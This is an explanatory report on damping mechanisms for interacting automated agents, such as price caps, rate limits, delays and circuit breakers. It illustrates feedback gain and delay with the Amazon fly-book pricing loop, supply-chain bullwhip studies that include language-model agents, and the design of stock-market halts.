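# Damping Mechanisms for Automated Agent Interactions

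## What damping mechanisms do and why interacting agents need them

A damping mechanism is a rule or device that weakens, slows or interrupts a self-reinforcing or oscillating interaction. Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices. Internet routers discard a packet once it has passed through too many machines, and mail servers limit how many messages one sender can send in an hour. Operators install these mechanisms because automated agents react to one another, so a small disturbance can grow into a crash or a flood of messages.

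In this report, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. This includes a short script that changes prices in an online shop, a bank's trading software, and a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to choose its next action. Two programs with rules only one line long can cause a spectacular failure when they interact, even if each rule makes commercial sense to the seller who wrote it.

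### Feedback, gain and delay

A feedback loop forms when an agent's action changes something the agent will later observe. The loop often runs through other agents. For example, one program lowers a price, a rival program responds, and the first program takes that response as its new input.

Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes further change in the same direction. For example, a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. Negative feedback is a loop in which a change causes a correction in the opposite direction, as when a thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold.

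Gain is the size of the response that each unit of change produces in one pass around a loop. In a positive loop, a disturbance dies out if the gain is below one and grows if it is above one. With a gain of 0.5, a one-dollar disturbance comes back as 50 cents, then as 25, and soon disappears. With a gain of 1.2, it comes back as $1.20, then as $1.44, and keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems*, a set of engineering lecture notes, applies the same test to the microphone, where the sound system is stable only if the combined gain of the outward and return paths is below one.

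Delay is the time between a change and the response to it. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, describes a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. She kept overshooting between hot and cold. Her corrections were negative feedback, and the delay made the temperature oscillate. In a positive feedback loop, a longer wait between passes slows the growth, which may give a person time to step in. A designer who adds delay therefore has to know which kind of loop it will affect.

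Damping is anything that makes a disturbance die away sooner. Meadows argues that reducing the gain of a positive loop usually achieves more than strengthening the negative loops around it, just as slowing a car down is better than asking for better brakes. This is a modeller's rule of thumb, and she called her ranking of interventions a work in progress. She also warns that most of the numbers people fight over in a system have little effect on its behaviour, unless they control something like the gain of a loop. For example, cutting a limit from 1,000 messages an hour to 900 won't stop a loop that can run away at 50.

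### Two programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted another copy, tracked the listings daily and described them in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The AI Incident Database has a copy of his account.

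Eisen worked out both rules from the prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. The bookseller Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, adds that some sellers overprice on purpose to suggest a better copy or a better shop.

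One full round multiplied each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. That product is the gain of the loop, and it gives a simple formula:

price after *n* rounds = starting price × 1.2684ⁿ

At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days and grows tenfold in about ten. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. Applying the formula for eight rounds from that price gives a figure within $50 of the April 18 peak of $23,698,655.93.

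On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97 through the same link that had driven the price up. If both rules had stayed in force, the prices would have taken about 51 rounds to climb back to the peak. That hypothetical climb is a convenient test for possible remedies.

A price cap is one damping mechanism. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $200, it would have reached that limit in the second round, and profnath's price would have settled at $199.66. Capping one seller limits both prices because each program sets its price by multiplying the other's by a fixed number. Designers of pricing software already know about caps. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants build their own pricing programs within a minimum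 and maximum price.

A pause is less certain to work. Suppose repricing stops for a week whenever a price doubles within seven days. The first halt would begin in the third round, at about $275. If a person checks the listing during that week and changes a rule, the climb ends. If nobody does, both programs resume, the price doubles again within three rounds and another halt begins. About 16 halts would delay the climb by some 16 weeks, but the price would still reach $23.7 million.

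The remaining remedy is to check the prices a program takes in. Eisen remarked that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced, but a check on incoming prices would have worked as well. If profnath's program had ignored any rival price more than ten times that of the cheapest used copy, it would have stopped following bordeebook after the fifth round, at $443, and the climb would have ended there. This check works only while the sellers of used copies set their prices independently. If all 17 listings had followed one another, the cheapest used price would have risen along with the prices it was meant to test.

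How often the programs ran also mattered. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* noted that checking prices only once a day had kept the loop from escalating further. At one round an hour, 51 rounds would take just over two days, and Gregory described sellers whose programs already repriced hourly.

In his experience the usual result was the opposite of a million-dollar book, with prices falling, often to a penny, and the seller making its money from the shipping charge. If two programs each undercut the other by 0.17 per cent, their combined gain is 0.9966. Because that is below one, the loop is stable in the engineer's sense, but the price settles towards zero. Keeping the gain below one prevents a runaway but does not ensure that the price settles at a sensible level. That would require a price floor.

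### Why numbers and speed raise the stakes

The fly book's price came from a slow loop between two sellers and was obviously absurd. In 2020, pricing experts still named competing programs among the likely causes of bizarre online prices, according to Fortune (2020). Loops can be harder to spot when many agents are involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, gives the example of a seller whose slight price cut sets off mass switching among shopping agents. The seller responds to the rush, and all the agents then act on that response, without needing any contact with one another. Their small reactions add up, so the whole loop can have a gain above one even though no single agent moves the price noticeably.

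Speed is the other concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that competition pushes owners to run agents that act much faster than their human overseers, leaving people little time to react when something goes wrong, as in the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs fell into a feedback loop. Bank runs and crashes are old, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers it new that loops of that speed and scale could occur outside high-frequency trading, where firms' programs trade in fractions of a second.

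*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which deals with insurance for AI agents, observes that anomalies among interacting agents have so far been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses. Insurers still limit their exposure by excluding some large shared failures from cover and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Because the record for AI agents is short and fairly mild, the case for damping their interactions relies heavily on older systems, of which financial markets are the best documented.

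### A few market terms

An exchange matches buyers with sellers under its own rules. Every order, which is an instruction to buy or sell, passes through the exchange's computers, so the exchange can refuse it, delay it or charge for it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and may have to wait. The order book is the exchange's list of waiting orders.

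Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far. Suppose that buyers are waiting for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.98 and 500 at $9.90. A market order to sell 500 shares uses up the first two bids and part of the third, leaving a best bid of $9.90, one per cent lower. With ten times as many shares waiting at each price, the whole order would go through at $10.00 and the price would not move. If a program sells 500 shares whenever the price falls by one per cent, its sale in the thin market causes the fall that triggers its next sale, while the same sale in the deep market causes no fall. The gain therefore depends on liquidity, even when the program is the same.

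Much of that liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Many may withdraw when trading looks dangerous, which raises the gain at a bad moment.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set future date. Traders deposit margin, a fraction of the contract's value, as security against losses, and must add to it when the price moves against them. A buyer who cannot add the extra money must sell, usually into a market that is already falling, which lowers the price further for everyone else holding the contract.

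### The choices open to a designer

The mechanisms differ in which part of the loop they act on, and each needs an enforcer with particular powers.

| What the designer does | Typical device | Part of the loop it acts on | Who must be able to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop activity | Circuit breaker: an automatic halt that starts when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold | Breaks the link between one agent's action and the next agent's response, for a time | The operator of the venue where actions take effect; several operators together if the same thing trades in several places |
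| Delay it | Speed bump: a deliberate delay before an order or message is processed. Jitter: a random addition to a waiting time | Time per pass; jitter also spreads out responses that would otherwise coincide | The operator of the message queue; an agent's owner can add jitter alone |
| Ration it | Rate limit: a cap on how many messages or actions an agent may send in a given time | Number of responses per agent | An operator that can tell one agent, or one owner, from another |
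| Price it | Message fee or transaction tax | Responses worth less to the owner than the charge | A body that can identify and bill the owner |
| Cap its size | Position limit: a cap on how much of one asset or contract a participant may hold | Largest response that one participant can produce | A body that sees a participant's total across accounts and venues |
| Limit how far messages travel | Hop limit: a counter that makes a message expire after a set number of forwardings | Length of the chain of agents | Every relay on the route, since each must lower the counter |
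| Make agents differ | Limits on how many agents share one model, data source or strategy | Number of agents that respond alike at the same moment | A supervisor or platform that can inspect many owners' agents |

The last column rules out many designs that seem sound in theory. An owner can put a price cap on its own program at any time, but competing owners have little reason to slow themselves down. Gregory noticed that even small booksellers felt they had to use repricing programs because their rivals did. A platform can impose a limit on everyone, but only if it knows who owns each agent. A cap of 100 messages per agent does little to restrain an owner who can register 50 agents. For a similar reason, the AI-agent markets proposed in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) would admit only agents with an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner.

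Two questions apply to each mechanism in the table: does it weaken the loop, and does it displace the risk? A cap weakens the loop as soon as it binds. A delay may leave the gain per pass unchanged, in which case its value depends on what people do with the time. Displacement is a fall in risk at one place, time or party that is matched by a rise at another. For example, if one exchange halts trading in a falling share while a second keeps it open, owners can send their sell orders to the second, and the first exchange's records won't show those sales. The second exchange may have fewer buyers, so that each sale moves the price further.

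## Measuring the feedback and checking whether delay will help

Before choosing a mechanism, a designer needs to know the loop's sign (whether it reinforces or corrects), its gain and its delay. The sign should be established first, because it determines whether added delay can do harm. It is also easy to miss, because the figures market regulators usually watch do not depend on it.

### Why volatility does not reveal the sign

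Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves this for a simple model of an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets their price by formula. Some traders follow the herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall, and others do the reverse. The return in each period, which is roughly the percentage change in price, is

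r(t) = β × D(t−1) + η(t)

Here D(t−1) is +1 if the previous return was positive and −1 if it was negative, and η(t) is the effect of news, with typical size *s*. The number β is the push from the traders, which is positive when herd followers outweigh their opponents and negative when the opponents outweigh them.

In two markets, one with β = *s* and the other with β = −*s*, traders push the price up half the time and down half the time, by the same amount. The markets therefore have the same volatility, turnover and frequency of large losses, and differ only in the order of events. Over 1,000 periods each has about 500 falls, which come in about 80 runs in the herding market and about 420 in the stabilising market. Aldridge calls each run a stress episode, and the average episode lasts 6.3 periods in the herding market and 1.2 in the stabilising market.

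Those two figures are based on counting every fall as stress, however small, and on assuming that the traders move the price as much as the news does. When Aldridge simulated slightly weaker feedback (β = 0.8*s*) and counted only falls larger than *s*, the averages were 1.72 and 1.04 periods. The gap is narrower, but a limit on volatility or turnover still can't distinguish the two markets.

### A test that compares successive periods

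The simplest test counts how often a return has the same sign as the one before it. Agreement more than half the time points to herding, and less than half points to correction. If the news follows a normal distribution and β is no larger than *s*, the chance of a wrong answer stays below δ once the number of periods *n* satisfies

n ≥ 9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ)

For a five per cent chance of error, the formula gives 27 periods if the feedback is as strong as the news, and about 2,700, or nearly four months of hourly data, if it is a tenth as strong. The formula is cautious because it guarantees that error rate, and a direct calculation from the normal distribution gives about 430 periods for the weaker feedback. Aldridge also proves that any test needs at least ½ × (s/β)² × ln(1/4δ) periods, which is about 80 in this case. In all three calculations, halving the strength of the feedback quadruples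 the data needed to detect it.

A designer can use the same data to estimate the strength of the feedback, β, by multiplying each return by the sign of the one before and taking the average, which cancels out the news. To estimate the delay, the designer can repeat the count with longer gaps between the two returns and look for the gap at which agreement is furthest from half. This goes beyond Aldridge's model, in which traders always respond after exactly one period.

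The model also assumes that each trader trades a fixed amount and looks only at the direction of the last move, and that the price responds in proportion to the net order flow. News is as likely to be good as bad, is independent from one period to the next, and always has the same typical size. The last assumption fails in real markets because turbulent hours cluster. In hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026, the variance of two-hour returns was 1.010 to 1.017 times what independent hours would produce, which is statistically indistinguishable from no feedback. Yet hours with losses above two per cent came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected by chance. Aldridge attributes the difference to the clustering. A designer should therefore compare signs among periods of similar volatility, and should sample about as fast as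 the agents react, since hourly prices would not show a loop that finishes in ten seconds.

### Fees, rebates and who will lean against the herd

Aldridge then adds profit-seeking traders who can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out, paying a fee on each round trip. Trading with the herd can be profitable because its next trade is predictable. Trading against it loses money at any fee, so a uniform fee can deter traders from following the herd but cannot induce any to oppose it.

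The uniform fee may not drive the riders away either. In one worked case, the fee is a fifth of the typical news move. If 15 per cent of the learning traders are riding at the start, under one per cent are riding at the end, but if 40 per cent are riding at the start, the share rises to 98 per cent. When all of them ride, the average run of falls lengthens from 2.62 periods to 3.59. In this example, a fee just under 0.22 of the news move would remove the riders from any starting point, so the uniform fee can work if the operator sets it high enough.

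Market makers trade against the herd because they earn a spread for it. On their own, they shorten the average run from 2.62 periods to 2.00. But in the model they all leave at once when the riders' capital passes 0.51 (on a scale where the herd's is 0.3), and they return only after it falls below 0.21. A rebate, which the venue pays to those who supply liquidity, raises both thresholds, so market makers stay longer and return sooner. Aldridge concludes that the venue should charge those who take liquidity and pay those who provide it. The analysis doesn't cover where the rebate money comes from, and it assumes that nobody is trading against an outside price. If the same asset trades elsewhere, arbitrage can provide some of the missing correction for free.

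### What delay does to a correcting loop

Suppose several agents share a pool of servers, and each sheds work when the load is above target and takes on more when it is below. Let *x* be the excess load and *d* the time between a change in the load and the agents' response. If the load is 100 requests over target and the agents together remove 50 requests a second, their rate of correction *k* is 0.5 per second. The loop is

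dx/dt = −k × x(t − d)

The agents respond to the load as it stood *d* seconds ago, so they can overshoot in both directions, as Meadows did with the shower tap. How bad this gets depends on the product *kd*, for which *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the ranges:

| Value of *kd* | What happens to a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Below 1/e (about 0.37) | It dies away without swinging |
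| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It swings above and below the target, less each time |
| Above π/2 | The swings grow |

Substituting a solution of the form e^(λt) gives λ = −k e^(−λd). On the border between shrinking and growing swings, λ is a purely imaginary number iω, and the two sides match only if ω = k and ωd = π/2. Hence kd = π/2, and one full swing takes 2π/ω, or four delays. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the same period for roots. A designer can use this to estimate the delay, since a load that cycles steadily every 12 seconds suggests a delay of about three seconds. For the lower threshold, Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, shows that λ has no real values once *kd* exceeds 1/e, and that for a given delay the loop settles fastest when *kd* = 1/e.

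With k = 0.5 per second and a delay of two seconds, *kd* is 1. A disturbance swings about every nine seconds, and each peak is roughly a fifth of the one before. If the operator adds another two seconds of delay to damp the swings, *kd* becomes 2 and the swings nearly double in size every 15 seconds, although no agent's rule has changed. The swings die out only if the total delay is below 3.14 seconds, so the operator could have added about one second. If the operator needed the full four-second delay, halving every agent's response would have brought *kd* back to 1.

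The number of agents also matters, because *k* is their combined response. A delay that is harmless with ten agents can make the system unstable with twenty.

### What delay does to a self-reinforcing loop

With the sign reversed, the loop is

dx/dt = g × x(t − d)

and the growth rate λ satisfies λ = g e^(−λd). As λ increases from zero, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls from *g*, so the two always meet at some positive value. Delay can slow the growth but never stop it. With *g* = 1 per second and a delay of one second, the growth rate is 0.57 per second, and *x* doubles every 1.2 seconds where it would have doubled every 0.7. A ten-second delay brings the rate down to 0.17, which still means doubling every four seconds. *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems* (2014) cites a proof that no other solution of the equation grows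 faster than this one.

If something else pulls *x* back at a rate *c*, the loop dies out when *g* is below *c* and runs away when *g* is above *c*, whatever the delay. This is the same rule as keeping the gain below one, with *g*/*c* as the gain.

### The bullwhip effect

Delay does more damage when agents form a chain and each reacts to the orders of the one before. Procter & Gamble's executives noticed this with Pampers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only a little, but distributors' orders varied more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. The company called this increase in variation the bullwhip effect.

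Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analyse four causes of this distortion. Firms treat each rise in orders as information about demand and revise their forecasts. When they expect a shortage, they inflate their orders to get a bigger share of the rationed stock. They also combine small orders into batches, and they stock up when prices are temporarily low. Each practice can be sensible for the firm that adopts it.

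Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, put a number on the part due to forecasting and delivery time. Their retailer predicts demand from the average of the last *p* periods and orders enough to restore a target stock. *L* is the delivery time in periods plus one. If demand is independent from one period to the next, then

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

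For *L* = 4 and *p* = 10, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12. Doubling *L* to 8 raises it to 3.88, because a longer wait requires a larger target stock, and each forecast revision then moves the target further. Averaging over 20 periods brings the bound back to 2.12, since only the ratio of *L* to *p* matters. However, the retailer then takes longer to notice a real change in demand. A retailer who never revised the target would order what customers had bought and amplify nothing. The model assumes the retailer can return surplus stock free of charge, which made little difference in the researchers' simulations.

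The ratios multiply along a chain. Simchi-Levi's lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, give formulas for the total amplification. For four stages, each with L = 4 and p = 10, the variance grows by a factor of at least 20 if each stage sees only its neighbour's orders, and by a factor of 9.3 if all four use the retailer's figures for customer demand.

### The beer game

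In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) watched people produce the effect in a board game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week decide how much beer to order from the next player up. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on.

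Sterman kept the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records, with 44 players in total. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand rose only once, by four cases, but factory orders rose by 28 on average, to a peak of 32. Orders and stocks rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks.

The players' main mistake was forgetting orders already on the way. Sterman compares this to a diner ordering another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. On a scale where 1 means counting outstanding orders in full, the players averaged 0.34. One factory manager, who ignored them altogether, ordered two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. Another counted them in full, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received. Afterwards, most players blamed customer demand,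 which they sketched as a large wave.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all players how demand was distributed, and the bullwhip effect persisted, so ignorance of demand doesn't fully explain it. Fu and Gonzalez found, however, that players improved significantly with repeated practice.

### Language-model agents in the same game

Language-model agents make much the same mistake. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles with random demand between zero and eight cases. Order variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain, and the agents consistently gave too little weight to goods on order. Replacing one agent above the retailer with a stronger reasoning model lowered that agent's costs but raised the chain's total costs. In the same game, a simple formula that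 subtracts incoming shipments before ordering produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), even the models that avoided human biases in a simpler ordering problem did poorly against the bullwhip effect.

Average results can still be good. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* that agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, ran the chain at 77 per cent lower cost than student teams. But results were inconsistent. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. Orders varied more between games at the factory than at the retailer, and more in later weeks than in early ones, even when customers bought four cases every week.

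Taking the majority answer from 10 or even 100 samples of each decision did not help, which suggests that the problem was how the models approached the task, not just random noise. A hard budget on orders cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 per cent for Qwen, which was already steadier. Training one shared Qwen model on simulated games, with feedback from all four positions, lowered its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each position on that position's costs did not remove the extreme orders. These are modest models from 2025, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini had already cut costs by 70 per cent, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

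The two studies have conflicting results on shared information. Jiang and colleagues found that showing every agent the others' stocks and backlogs reduced order variance in every team they tried. Long and colleagues found that sharing customer demand helped, but sharing stock levels or goods in transit often made the swings worse. The set-ups differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict. It seems safer to have ordinary code subtract pending actions than to show an agent the list and rely on it to do the subtraction.

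### Deciding whether a delay is safe

1. Record the quantity of concern at about the speed the agents react. Count how often successive changes have the same sign, separately for calm and turbulent periods. If there is too little data to settle the sign, treat the loop as a correcting one, since that is where delay can cause the instability.

2. If the loop reinforces itself, estimate *g* and solve λ = g e^(−λd) for the total delay. A hundredfold rise takes 4.6/λ. With *g* = 1 per minute and a one-minute delay, that is about eight minutes, up from under five without the delay. If nobody can step in within eight minutes, use a cap or a halt.

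3. If the loop corrects itself, estimate *k* for all the agents together and multiply it by the whole delay, existing and added. Below 0.37 the delay is safe in this model. Between 0.37 and 1.57 expect swings that fade, and leave a margin for more agents joining. Above 1.57, reduce the agents' response or don't add the delay.

4. If the agents form a chain, work out the amplification at each stage and multiply the results. Where agents forecast from recent data, lengthen the averaging period in proportion to *L*. Have software subtract actions that are already under way.

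5. Introduce the delay in small steps and repeat the measurement after each one. Measure again under stress, because a market that corrects itself while market makers are present may start to reinforce itself when they leave.

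## Setting a circuit breaker: trigger, scope, length and restart

American stock exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent in one day. A presidential commission had concluded that buyers ran out and computer systems failed during the crash, and that a planned halt was better than an accidental one. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have since changed nearly every setting. A designer has to choose what to measure, what to halt, how long the halt lasts and how activity restarts.

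### What to measure

The simplest trigger is a fall in price from the previous day's close. It is easy to check, and nobody can argue afterwards about whether it should have fired.

The unit matters, though, because a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage fall as an index rises. The 1988 rule's first trigger was a drop of 250 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 per cent. The exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but by October 27, 1997 that was only 4.54 per cent, a drop the index had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. That day the rule halted trading for the first time, for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and set off a second trigger, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found little evidence that liquidity had run short. The exchanges switched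 to percentages the next year. The current triggers, which date from 2012, are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies.

A fixed percentage threshold can also become unsuitable when a market grows more volatile. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one per cent, a five per cent move almost never happens. If the standard deviation rises to three per cent, about one day in ten ends with a move that large. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, recommends wider thresholds for markets that are volatile to begin with. A designer can automate this adjustment by dividing each move by a measure of recent volatility. However, this loosens the trigger as a crisis builds, so the threshold needs an upper limit in percentage terms.

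A trigger can also compare the current price with the price a few minutes earlier, five in the case of Hong Kong's exchange. This kind of trigger catches sudden jumps but misses slow declines, even serious ones.

Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Madhavan (1992) had proposed a similar trigger, tied to recent trading volume and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, now has a mechanism close to that idea. With a liquidity trigger, a steep fall on bad news doesn't stop the market as long as there are still buyers. However, traders can change how an order book looks by placing and cancelling orders, so this trigger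 is easier to manipulate than one based on completed trades.

The designer also has to choose which price to watch. The Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product, because one large order can briefly push a single product's price out of line. Relying on one company to calculate the index was a weakness, so the group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate it independently.

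### How often a trigger fires by mistake

If one-minute price changes follow a normal distribution, the chance of a fall of more than three standard deviations in any given minute is 0.00135. A trigger set at that threshold would fire an average of 0.53 times in a 390-minute American trading day (390 × 0.00135), or about once every two days with nothing wrong. At five standard deviations, the chance is 0.000000287 a minute, which means one false alarm in about 35 years.

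Real price changes have fat tails: very large moves are far more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares the normal distribution with a fat-tailed alternative, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Trigger, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 3 | Once every 1.9 days | 2.7 times a day |
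| Fall of more than 5 | Once in about 35 years | Once every 1.6 days |

To have one false alarm a year, the designer would need a threshold of 4.3 standard deviations in the first case and about 27 in the second. Tails differ between markets, so it is better to run a proposed trigger over several years of records, including at least one bad year, and count how often it would have fired.

An average rate can still mislead because alarms cluster. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell at least seven per cent below its previous close on 16 days, or about once every four years. Four of those days came within eight trading days in March 2020.

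The rate of false alarms also grows with the number of things watched. If 500 stocks each have a five-standard-deviation trigger, one of them will halt about every 18 days, even if price moves are normally distributed. Requiring the move to last removes some false alarms. Korea's exchange waits until the price has stayed beyond the threshold for a minute, so one stray trade can't set off a pause.

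### What to halt

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about nine per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon and rebounded within minutes. The rule at the time required a ten per cent fall and allowed no first-level halt after 2:30, so even a slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading.

CME's own circuit breaker paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at about 2:45, after a rapid five per cent drop. Shares began to rebound at about the same time, which fits the idea that the pause let buyers return, although a single event can't establish it. Individual shares had no such breaker, and about 14 per cent of securities fell more than ten per cent below their 2:40 price. Some traded at one cent.

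Regulators responded with halts for single stocks, which they later replaced with a price band called Limit Up-Limit Down. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, which is enough to stop a one-cent trade without a pause. The band is centred on the average trade price over the previous five minutes. It extends five per cent either way for the largest companies and the most active exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's), and ten per cent for most other securities, with wider bands for very low-priced ones. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes.

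Halting one asset is a good choice if the problem is confined to it, because everything else keeps running. But if the asset has close substitutes, the selling can move to them. A whole-market halt prevents this only if every connected venue stops at the same time. In March 2020, each US market-wide halt covered more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series (an option is a right to buy or sell at a set price). CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt message, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

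A halt for automated orders only falls between these two. It stops the orders that designers suspect of driving the loop and lets people keep trading. The operator has to define which orders count as automated, and any trader outside the definition gains an advantage while the others wait. The United States had such a rule from 1988 to 1999, and Korea still does.

### How long to stop

The right length for a halt depends on who has to act during it. Five seconds is enough for market makers' software to check its data and post new prices, but too short for a fund manager who needs to read the news or find cash. American exchanges started with halts of one and two hours. They halved them in 1996 because brokers' systems had become faster at handling large order imbalances. Since 2012, halts at the first two trigger levels have lasted 15 minutes.

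A longer halt gives people more time but also locks them into their positions for longer. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares can't sell them to reduce the debt during the halt, and someone who needs cash can't raise it. Both therefore have a reason to sell before the halt begins, and the longer the halt, the stronger that reason is.

A timed halt also needs a latest start time and a limit on repeats. American first- and second-level halts can't begin at or after 3:25 p.m., which leaves time to reopen before the market closes at 4:00. Each level can be triggered only once a day, so a price hovering around seven per cent down can't keep stopping the market. The stated length of a halt is a minimum. In March 2020, some S&P 500 stocks took up to 15 minutes to reopen after the halt had officially ended.

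### How to reopen

If trading simply resumes after a halt, the first orders may reach a nearly empty order book. Most exchanges therefore reopen with a call auction, which collects orders for a while and then executes them together at one price. Madhavan argued that a troubled market should switch to auctions instead of halting completely, because auctions still provide price information when dealers refuse to quote.

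Some American exchanges also put a collar on the reopening auction, which extends the auction if the price would fall outside a set range. This gives other traders time to respond. After the March 2020 halts, exchange-traded funds with such a collar were less likely to hit another pause within 5 or 30 minutes than funds without one. This evidence is only suggestive, because funds on different exchanges may differ in other ways. Nasdaq, which had no such collar at the time, has since added one.

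A related market can reopen first and supply a price. Since October 2020, CME has restarted its stock index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that share traders can see five minutes of futures prices before their own market reopens.

Practice also helps. Firms told the Working Group that differences between exchanges' rules for placing and cancelling orders had caused some confusion during the first halt. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth. The group attributed this partly to experience and partly to the gradual fall that day, which meant every stock was trading before the halt. It recommended that large trading firms take part in at least one rehearsal a year. The five most active firms usually accounted for a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in ordinary opening auctions, so a restart could go badly if two or three of them stayed away.

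### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the selling that triggers it. In an early model by Subrahmanyam (1994), some investors have to trade whatever happens. When they fear a halt, they trade earlier, crowding into a period with less liquidity and making the price more volatile.

In a made-up example, a fund has to sell 1,000 shares today. Selling them all at once would push the price down and cost the fund an extra $100, while being stuck with them during a halt would cost it $400. The fund spreads out its sales if it thinks the chance of a halt is below one in four, and sells everything immediately if it thinks the chance is higher. Selling immediately lowers the price, which makes a halt more likely and pushes the next fund past its own threshold, so the circuit breaker adds a positive feedback loop to the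 market.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), finds a similar effect without assuming that anyone is forced to trade. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. If the price falls by a set fraction, the market closes for the rest of the period.

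Nobody can sell during the closure, so bad news could ruin an optimist who still owed money. Optimists must therefore be free of debt when the market closes. Suppose they own 60 per cent of the wealth and 80 per cent of the shares. Without borrowing they can hold at most 60 per cent of the shares, so they have to sell 20 per cent of all shares. Only the pessimists can buy, so the price at the closure depends only on what they think the shares are worth, however little money they have. Optimists know this in advance and start selling as the price nears the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it.

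The rise in volatility is larger when the pessimists own little of the wealth, because the ordinary price is then further above their valuation. The breaker reduces the number of days with a very wide gap between the highest and lowest price, but moderately wide gaps become more common and minute-to-minute volatility rises. A designer who sets a threshold by counting past alarms in records from before the breaker existed will get a count that is too low, and may pick a threshold that is too tight.

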